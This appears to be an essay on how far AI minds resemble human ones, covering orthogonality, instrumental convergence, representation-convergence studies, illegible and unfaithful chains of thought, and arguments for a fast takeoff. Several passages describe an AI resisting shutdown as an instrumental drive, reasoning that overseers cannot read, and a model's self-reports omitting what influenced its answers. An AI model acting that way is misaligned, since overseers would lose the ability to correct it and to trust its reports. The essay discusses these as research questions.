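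Part of his reason is that an AI has different hardware and a different design, so there is no reason to expect its abilities to develop in human proportions. Suppose an AI improves quickly at programming, more slowly at mathematics and slowest at judging people. By the time its judgement of people reaches the human level, its programming and mathematics will already be far above that level, so it will never match a human at all three at once.

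He also argues that an AI that reached the human level would not stay there. He borrows a term from Go, in which a group of stones survives as long as it has a "liberty", an empty point next to it. An AI's liberties are its ways of improving, which are faster chips, more chips, better programming by people and its own work on itself. It would stay at the human level only if it lost all of them at exactly that level. He thinks this would be as unlikely a coincidence as the human level being the limit for all possible minds.

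The history of LLMs supports what he says about balance, since they have always combined superhuman and subhuman abilities, a pattern Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. That history gives less support to the idea that AI would pass quickly through the human range. LLMs have been ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others for years, so an uneven mixture of abilities can last.

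Learning from human data is also a reason, other than coincidence, that AI might slow down near the human level. It may be hard for a system that learns by imitation to get much beyond the people it imitates.

### Learning from experience instead of from people

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI is approaching this limit and will get past it by learning from its own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to differ from LLMs trained on human data in several ways:

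- They will keep learning over months or years, instead of starting again with each conversation.
- They will act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards will come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material, instead of an expert's opinion of a proposal.
- They will plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

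An LLM can in principle carry out any computation in words, by writing down each intermediate result and using it in the next step. But Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation. Symbols, or continuous quantities that never become words, might be more efficient. An agent that learns how to think by seeing what works could discover such a medium for itself.

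They add that imitation passes on mistakes. An AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and an AI that learned from people 300 years ago might have explained them by Newtonian mechanics. Either AI would have needed experiments to find a better explanation.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more while a proof checker checked which ones worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

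AlphaProof had unusually good feedback, because a proof checker determines definitively whether a proof is valid, and most real problems have nothing like it. It also writes its proofs in a formal language that people designed, so they can check the results of its unfamiliar search. The physics example doesn't establish non-human reasoning, only that experience can completely change what a mind believes. People moved from explaining the world with spirits to Newtonian physics and then quantum mechanics by doing experiments, and they still thought like humans afterward.

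The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* raises the related objection that going beyond existing human knowledge doesn't require going beyond language, because language can carry new observations and disagreements as well as old answers. Efficiency is the better argument for non-human reasoning. If an agent's reward depends only on the result, nothing in the reward keeps its reasoning in English. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this could make AI systems harder to interpret.

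An agent like this would learn in a more human way than an LLM does. As Silver and Sutton note, people and animals also learn by acting over a lifetime. But the agent's representations could be much less familiar to us than an LLM's.

Silver restated the idea in a WIRED interview in April 2026, according to *The Shape of the Ask* (rustj, 2026). He has left DeepMind to pursue it at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from Experience* (2026) puts its reported first funding round at around a billion dollars. The two approaches overlap more than the talk of separate eras suggests, because LLM developers also use a measured result when they reward code for passing tests.

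### From strange thoughts to strange goals

A seed AI could think in a completely unfamiliar way without wanting unfamiliar things or being dangerous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One caveat is that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns the earth into paperclip factories. Greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips, but would not give it a reason to want something else.

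The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Similarly, we can't infer which minds people will build from the variety of minds that are possible. In practice, the same training could produce both an AI's intelligence and its goals, and so link the two.

Bostrom expects an AI's goals to be unlike ours because our motives come from evolution and an AI's would not. In an extract on the blog Afflictor, he writes that an AI can be far less humanlike in its motives than "a green scaly space alien". The alien would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI reasons, so it would apply equally to an AI that reasoned exactly as we do but whose designers had given it a different reward.

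Unfamiliar goals need not be hostile either. Yudkowsky uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of reasoning that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. That only follows if the superintelligence would want to make them. People make the same mistake when they conclude that an AI will wipe us out, or cure our diseases, because it could. In an interview in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Bostrom says he is concerned about an AI that very competently pursues an objective different from what we really want, not one that hates or resents us.

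Bostrom uses a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why an AI with a different objective might come into conflict with us. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro lists drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that looks for a cancer treatment could both use more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off too early. On this account, the danger comes from intermediate goals that an AI would share with us, even if its mind were otherwise strange. The seriousness of the danger depends on how powerful the AI is, whether its goal can ever be finished, and whether it also cares about people.

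Unfamiliar thinking can still be dangerous indirectly. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that if an AI doesn't share the sources of human ability, people will find it hard to understand, and therefore hard to align with the goals they intend. An engineer who can't follow an AI's reasoning may not notice that it has learned the wrong goal until the AI acts on it. This seems to be the best reason to connect unfamiliar thinking with danger, and it applies even if the AI isn't hostile.

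A human-like mind would be easier to understand, but it would not necessarily be kind. Kind and cruel people share the same basic brain design. An accurate emulation of a cruel person would be cruel, and could also be fast and easy to copy. Human-like motives include ambition and resentment as well as affection, so anyone who wants a kind AI must specify which human motives it should have.

### A harmless mind unlike ours

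Shanahan describes a non-human mind that would have little reason to harm anyone. He complains that fiction and popular media usually portray superintelligence as either benevolent or psychopathic, and that both are human stereotypes. He wants to imagine an AI that is better than us in kind, which would require overcoming some limitation built into human thought. A human-level AI that was merely faster, larger or more numerous would not qualify.

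Shanahan picks our idea of the self as the limitation. A creature that can distinguish how things seem from how they are can do science. It can also wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion, and conclude that it can be certain only of "I think, I am". It then sees itself as a self cut off from the world, and gets stuck on questions such as what consciousness is or whether it would survive as a copy of its brain. Shanahan thinks we find it hard to let go of this self because our minds evolved to protect one body over one lifetime. Buddhist texts and Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy point to a way past it, which Shanahan calls the post-reflective condition, but there is little reliable evidence that anyone has fully reached it.

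Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that regularly split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. A society of such creatures could still do science if the splits and mergers were far enough apart to allow a connected train of thought. But when they considered Descartes's doubt, they would have no lasting "I" to be certain of, and would conclude only that "there is thought". Software could live this way more easily than any animal, because digital memories are easier to copy and join.

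Shanahan thinks such an AI's motives would be unlikely to fit either stereotype. He sees no reason to expect it to want to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI better than us in kind were like this, the intelligence explosion would stop there. He doesn't predict this outcome. An AI might improve itself enormously before reaching the post-reflective condition, and a powerful and destructive AI might never reach it.

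He suggests that the condition is the only route to a mind strictly superior to ours. This assumes that creative thought needs a brain-like organisation, that anything organised this way can suffer, and that a mind able to reflect on its suffering would want to be free of it. Each assumption is open to doubt, and an AI that reasoned well without any capacity to suffer would show that at least one of them is false.

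Losing the sense of self would also reduce the danger less than it seems, because self-preservation in Omohundro's sense doesn't depend on fear of death or belief in a lasting self. An AI that thought only "there are paperclips to make" would still have a reason to stop people from switching off the machines that make them.

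## How far today's AI systems resemble human thought

Today's AI systems resemble people most in what they treat as similar. A language model, like a person, groups almonds with food and satellites with electronics. AI systems resemble people less in how they get from a question to an answer. Most experiments measure internal representations, which are only one of the five ways a mind can be like ours, and their results conflict on whether AI becomes more human-like as it improves.

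### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The numbers from two different networks can't be compared directly, but researchers can check which items each network places close together. If both networks put a spaniel near a poodle and far from a bridge, they represent the three in similar ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks get better, they converge on one representation, whatever their design and whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are likewise partial records of the same reality, so a network that models either of them well enough should end up modelling that reality. If this is right, Yudkowsky's map of possible minds matters less than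 it seems, because capable minds of very different design would still represent the world in the same way.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect the representations in different networks to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

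They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied. They then compared models that had learned only from text with models that had learned mainly from images, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found its 10 nearest neighbours in both networks and counted the overlap:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10, averaged over all items

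Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

### How much of the convergence is real

Large networks can look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. First, on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, chance similarity rises with the length of the vectors representing those items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely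 to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, measuring the similarity again many times, and counting only what exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, though not at the same distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

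Huh and colleagues measured agreement about neighbours on only 1,024 captioned pictures. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, where a vision model can pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The score for a typical pair of one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in equally crowded collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the fall.

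When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, instead of the nearest 10, agreement between text and image models stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests missing detail in the text is not the main cause of the difference.

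Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend, using an extended set of 55 models. They found that agreement with vision models levels off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rise, even among models trained only to predict text.

This does not rule out a modest version of the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to account for how a system uses its representations. Even if two models agree with each other, they can still differ from us, so comparing them with people requires separate experiments.

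### Which objects belong together

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave AI models a psychology task that involves picking the odd one out of three everyday objects. The full set of 1,854 objects yields about 1.06 billion possible triplets. They used 4.7 million for which they already had answers from a total of more than 12,000 people. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs.

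Each set of answers yielded 66 dimensions that predict the choices, such as how much an object has to do with food or animals. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human one. Neither model had dimensions for particular colours like red or black, although people often choose by colour. The models split some categories more finely than people do. For example, GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks.

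This is good evidence that the models make human-like judgements, but only indirect evidence about their internal representations, because Du and colleagues inferred the dimensions from the models' answers. In two open models whose vectors they could inspect, similarities based on answers correlated only moderately with similarities based on the vectors (0.55 in one and 0.38 in the other). In the second model, the answers were also much closer to human judgements than the vectors were, so a model's answers can apparently be more human-like than its internal representations.

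Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap when they compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The ratings were close for features such as emotion, but much less so for what a thing feels like or how one moves to use it. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and that the improvement was associated with its additional training on images. The gap may therefore shrink as models learn from more kinds of data.

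### Comparisons with brain recordings

To compare a model with a brain, researchers give both the same story or picture. They fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's vectors, and test it on material they held back. A high correlation between the predicted and measured activity means that the vectors contain information that the brain also carries, but not that the two process it in the same way.

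Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of 10 epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They kept the data from 160 electrodes that responded to language and tested how well models with between 82 million and 70 billion weights predicted it. Larger models predicted the recordings better, but the gains stopped at around 7 billion weights, and one model with 66 billion did worse. The study used old models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, and did not test any that were trained to reason.

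A model's match with the brain also stops improving early in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of 34 snapshots of models taken during training, up to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The match peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell. It followed the models' command of grammar, not their ability to use language to get things done. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link to grammar. Models come to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than the right as they learn grammar, not as they improve on tests of understanding.

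Predicting brain activity well seems to matter for a model's language ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) altered models to predict brain activity poorly while trying to preserve their ability to model text, and these models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models. But an LLM gains most of what makes it useful for AI research after the first few billion tokens of training, seemingly without becoming any more brain-like in this way. The brain recordings were made while people listened to a podcast, not while they designed experiments or fixed code, so they cannot show whether models do such work as people do.

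In vision, two studies point in opposite directions. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of one vision model, DINOv3, and compared them with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Larger versions matched the brain better, although having about 50 times as many weights raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. Longer training also helped. The models first came to match areas that handle simple visual features, and much later the prefrontal areas, which also develop late in children.

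Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of vision models with recordings from monkeys' visual neurons. Models that were better at naming the object in a picture also predicted the neurons' responses better, up to about 70% accuracy on a standard test. Above that level, the most accurate models predicted the responses worse. A 2023 model that beats people on a version of this test matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

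Both results can be right. Raugel and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied model size, while Linsley and colleagues compared a decade of models that engineers designed in different ways to score well. Scale by itself may increase the likeness slightly, while competition for accuracy rewards any method that works, including ones brains don't use.

Linsley and colleagues found some evidence that image-recognition models identify objects differently from people. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that show what the object is, then calculated which parts influenced the models' decisions. As models passed human accuracy, the parts they used matched the parts people marked less closely. Some models relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. A model that relies on watermarks will make mistakes that no person would make, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.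 Earlier research had found that people can suddenly fail to recognise an object when a small part of an already minimal picture is removed, whereas the models of the time showed no such sharp drop in recognition.

### From the question to the answer

Models that share a representation can still reason differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where its internal activity begins to indicate whether its answer will be right. The average similarity between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

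Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a question in similar ways but don't share a way of reasoning about it. But part of the drop can be explained by the models' different vocabularies of word fragments, since late layers prepare the output. High scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because in a baseline comparison, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612.

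The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), the opposite of what Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They haven't tested this explanation, and in one well-known example, a model adds by a method nobody teaches in school.

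Researchers at Anthropic traced which internal features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and described the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together, these results give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It probably gave this explanation because it learned to add by predicting correct sums but learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote. Psychologists have often found that people also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, so the mismatch is quite human. But it makes a model's description of its reasoning poor evidence that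 it reasons like us, and a seed AI could not rely on such descriptions to find out what to improve.

Other findings from the same research look more like human thought. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyme for the second line before starting that line, much as a poet might. It also uses some of the same internal features for an idea in English, French and Chinese, and shares a larger proportion of features between languages than a smaller model does. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network, even for short prompts, so these are only examples of how Claude thinks.

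### Chess ideas that people had missed

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, so its unfamiliar ideas about the game cannot be distorted copies of human ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal activity for concepts that affect its choice of moves. They kept those that another version of the program could learn and that AlphaZero's games reflected better than human games did. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at solving such positions.

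With only four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The result still suggests that people can understand ideas they have not thought of themselves. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge about chess that no person had, but that people can learn it. However, they selected concepts that were teachable, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much of AlphaZero's knowledge cannot be taught.

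Grandmasters who learn AlphaZero's concepts share some of its representations, but they can't search tens of thousands of positions a second, as it does.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Reinforcement learning can make an LLM's written reasoning less human. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers in the right format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for staying in one language, although the language reward made the model slightly less accurate.

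Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many produced passages that neither people nor other AI models could follow, then gave a clear answer. Claude models were an exception. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, so the unreadable parts seemed to help it reach correct answers. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were not more accurate. Some of the unreadable text may be a private shorthand, and some may be a harmless by-product of training that never rewarded clarity.

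Readable reasoning can also omit what influenced a model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. *TRACE* (2026), which cites this result, also points to a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it had already learned from text. If so, the reasoning would remain largely human in origin, even where the wording had drifted.

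Some researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning without words. In Coconut (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta took the vector that a small model would normally turn into its next word and fed it straight back in as the next input. The model solved 34% of school mathematics problems, against 43% for one that reasoned in words. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possible paths, it solved 97%, against 78%. A vector seems able to hold several possible next steps at once, instead of committing the model to one as a word does. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a larger model, with 3.5 billion weights, that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each word. It solved more problems when it ran the block more times.

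These experiments give some support to Silver and Sutton's expectation that agents will find better ways to think than in human language, though developers can train a model to keep its reasoning in readable human language, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Where the likeness comes from

The AI systems that most resemble us learned from material that people made, which limits what anyone can infer from them about a seed AI. The most direct evidence comes from Raugel and colleagues, who trained the same vision model on 10 million images of three kinds. The version trained on ordinary photographs, which mostly show things people care about from a human point of view, matched the human brain better than the versions trained on satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three kinds of image show the real world, so a human-like representation must also depend on which parts of it a system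 sees.

Researchers can also build in the resemblance deliberately. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes vision models that learned from a large set of simulated human odd-one-out judgements. Their agreement with people rose by 21% to 74%, depending on the model. Linsley and colleagues also made models more human-like by training them to use the parts of a picture that people consider important. Huh and colleagues warn that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make AI systems converge towards us even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect systems built for a single purpose to be free to take shortcuts.

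Language models also learn from far more language than people do. A child hears about 100 million words in the first ten years, while a model trained on 5 trillion tokens has read nearly 40,000 times as much. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), models trained on only 100 million words already predict brain activity almost as well as the best models. So a model can resemble the brain on this measure after training on about as much language as a child hears, but it needs vastly more to become as capable as today's LLMs. These comparisons do not capture whatever lets people learn so much from so little, and it could be an important part of how people think.

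AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, which makes it a rare test of which human concepts an AI develops without human data. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in its network many concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material and threats to the king. The rules of chess make these concepts useful to any strong player. Schut and colleagues later found other concepts in the same program that people had missed. A seed AI that stopped learning from us might likewise keep the concepts that its tasks make useful to any mind. The satellite and microscope experiments suggest that it would lose some of the others, and AlphaZero's way of choosing a move suggests that a seed AI could still think differently from us with the concepts we share.

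## The case that a fast explosion needs human-like cognition

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model, so the brain seems to have a way of learning that today's AI lacks. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from discovering that method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025 and added to since, he predicts a very fast takeoff driven by brain-like AGI, meaning a general AI whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the human brain's. His is the fullest current case for linking a fast takeoff to human-like cognition. Older arguments for the link start from the difficulty of designing complex systems, the need for a self-improving AI to understand itself, or the role of culture in human intelligence.

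### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's argument has four steps:

1. A fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one.
2. LLMs lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence.
3. Sooner or later, somebody will find it.
4. Once an AI that uses it does anything impressive, superintelligence will take very little further work.

Byrnes's evidence for the first step is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns to see, speak and plan. Even if the cortex is more complicated than that, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each is roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing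 to do with the brain. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans have used this one brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any use on the African savannah.

The essay states the second step as a belief and gives little argument for it. Byrnes thinks the limit arises because LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which brings abilities quickly but makes it unclear how to go much beyond what people already know. He thinks people learn differently. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas an LLM that trains on Bob's remark becomes more likely to repeat it.

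Reinforcement learning might remove this limit, but Byrnes argued in mid-2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that it contributes less than people think. One reader took from the post that a model can learn something from every token it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. For example, if a model writes 10,000 tokens and is graded only on whether its answer is right, the grade carries at most one bit of information.

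For the fourth step, Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero. A system that can't imitate people has to learn from scratch, and most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human. More training then takes it far beyond that level. An AI that had reached human level could also use the advantages software has over brains, such as copying itself and running on extra hardware.

### How little he thinks it would take

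Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training at less than a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his limit is about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for a couple of weeks. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and two weeks is about 1.2 million seconds, so the training would use up to

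10 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations

which is consistent with his limit. A commenter on the essay puts the computing in a human lifetime higher, at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and says this would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Even that is cheap enough for a small company. Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so governments could not control it by watching a few giant data centres.

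Byrnes expects the research needed to reach superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years, over 0 to 2 calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, assumes millions of person-years to cover the same gap. At the low end of Byrnes's range, a single training run would produce an AI that was already superintelligent by the time anyone noticed that the approach mattered.

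These figures start from when brain-like AI first does something that people recognise as a step towards general intelligence, such as useful research that LLMs can't do. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before that, and in 2025 he thought the new approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

All of this could happen without recursive self-improvement. The LLM-based scenarios assume that AI gets harder and harder to improve, but that the number of AIs doing the research grows even faster, which produces a fast takeoff. Byrnes thinks that with the right algorithm, each further step will be easy enough for an ordinary team of people. AI that did AI research would only shorten an already short period. He thinks that by the time a brain-like AI was that good at research, it would be just as good at everything else, and the dangerous moment would have passed.

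A brain-like learning algorithm would not necessarily make an AI kind. Byrnes thinks kindness depends on social instincts that come from the brain's reward system, and much of his research is about how these instincts work. Unless researchers first make a conceptual breakthrough, he expects a brain-like AI to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

### Would somebody have found it already?

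Byrnes associates one common objection with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for arguing that takeoff will be gradual. The objection is that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it, because inventions worth that much money rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive all at once.

Byrnes agrees that this is rare, but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. His best example is causal inference, which confused many able researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. But none of his examples shows a heavily funded field being overturned within two years by a method that had looked useless.

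Byrnes relies more on the cortex itself. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and none has led to more than toy simulations. If one of them were correct and complete, people could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does, so there is certainly something left to discover. But the size of the genome limits only the length of the algorithm's description, and a short program can still be extremely hard to find, as the Gödel machine's search for proofs showed.

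Another objection in Christiano's style is that more hardware and more copies could make up for a clumsy algorithm, so an early version of brain-like AI might be useful long before the efficient one exists. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that allows an AI to be impressive but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

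One critic in the comments suggests that the first brain-like AI might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that making it more efficient would take a while. The critic expects a system on a huge cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This seems likely to me, since the data centres built for LLMs would be available. In a reply added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes argues that insofar as LLMs have become more efficient through many small improvements, this is because they depend on enormous amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI would not. Nobody can test his claim without an early brain-like AI to experiment on.

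The same critic disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The critic estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player, if one chose the best design at each scale. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough for human level, the same increase would require 300 to 3,000 chips, which a large company could supply in a day. The correction makes his low estimate less likely, but would not by itself make his takeoff slow.

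### One algorithm or many parts

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that intelligence has a core to find. He thinks it is mostly a large collection of tools and knowledge that people acquired separately. In his view, a new insight adds only one part among thousands, so no small team should expect to leap ahead of the rest of the world.

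Byrnes answers that people don't need to be redesigned for each new job. Someone with an ordinary human brain can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Economists expect humans to do the research that adapts AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers expect AIs to do it. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it, because a general AI will work out industrial design or robotics for itself, as people do.

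These views overlap more than they seem to. The person at the controls has one learning algorithm but has also spent decades acquiring the kind of parts Hanson means. Byrnes does not expect a new superintelligence to know everything. If asked about cryptocurrency for the first time, it might spend a day reading and experimenting, which for such a fast mind would be months or years of study. Hanson and Byrnes therefore disagree largely about how quickly an AI could acquire the parts and how many it could get from books.

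A related objection is that even if there is a common algorithm, it has many components. Since each step in evolution has to be useful, the brain may contain, say, 20 separate innovations. A few of them might be enough for a mediocre general AI, with years of work still to go. Another commenter replies that we need not develop the components in the order evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

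Byrnes replies that a half-finished version would not impress anyone, because it would do nothing that LLMs can't already do. This makes his forecast easier to defend but less dramatic. The better LLMs get, the more a new kind of AI must do to impress anyone, and the closer it will then be to superintelligence. The short gap he predicts could therefore partly reflect how far LLMs had already come. If so, brain-like AI would arrive in a world that LLMs had already changed a great deal, whereas he expects a world not wildly different from that of 2025.

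The critic who raised efficiency also points out that a 30-page guide could cover the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research. I find this the most damaging objection because, even if Byrnes is right that the core is simple, it is a reason to doubt that the rest would be quick.

### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

In early 2026, Byrnes said he had stopped predicting that LLMs would plateau, because they keep getting better at many things, much as chess engines keep getting better at chess. But he still expected them to struggle more the further they went beyond what humans had already worked out. He imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans started with nothing and invented language, science and technology, but he doubted that the LLMs would do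 anything similar.

His reason was that an LLM has to keep a new idea in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, while a person's brain changes as the person learns. He allowed that an LLM might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but he did not think it could then absorb the concept, work with it for months and build further concepts on it.

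The rest of the year tested this. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In October the company released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on it.

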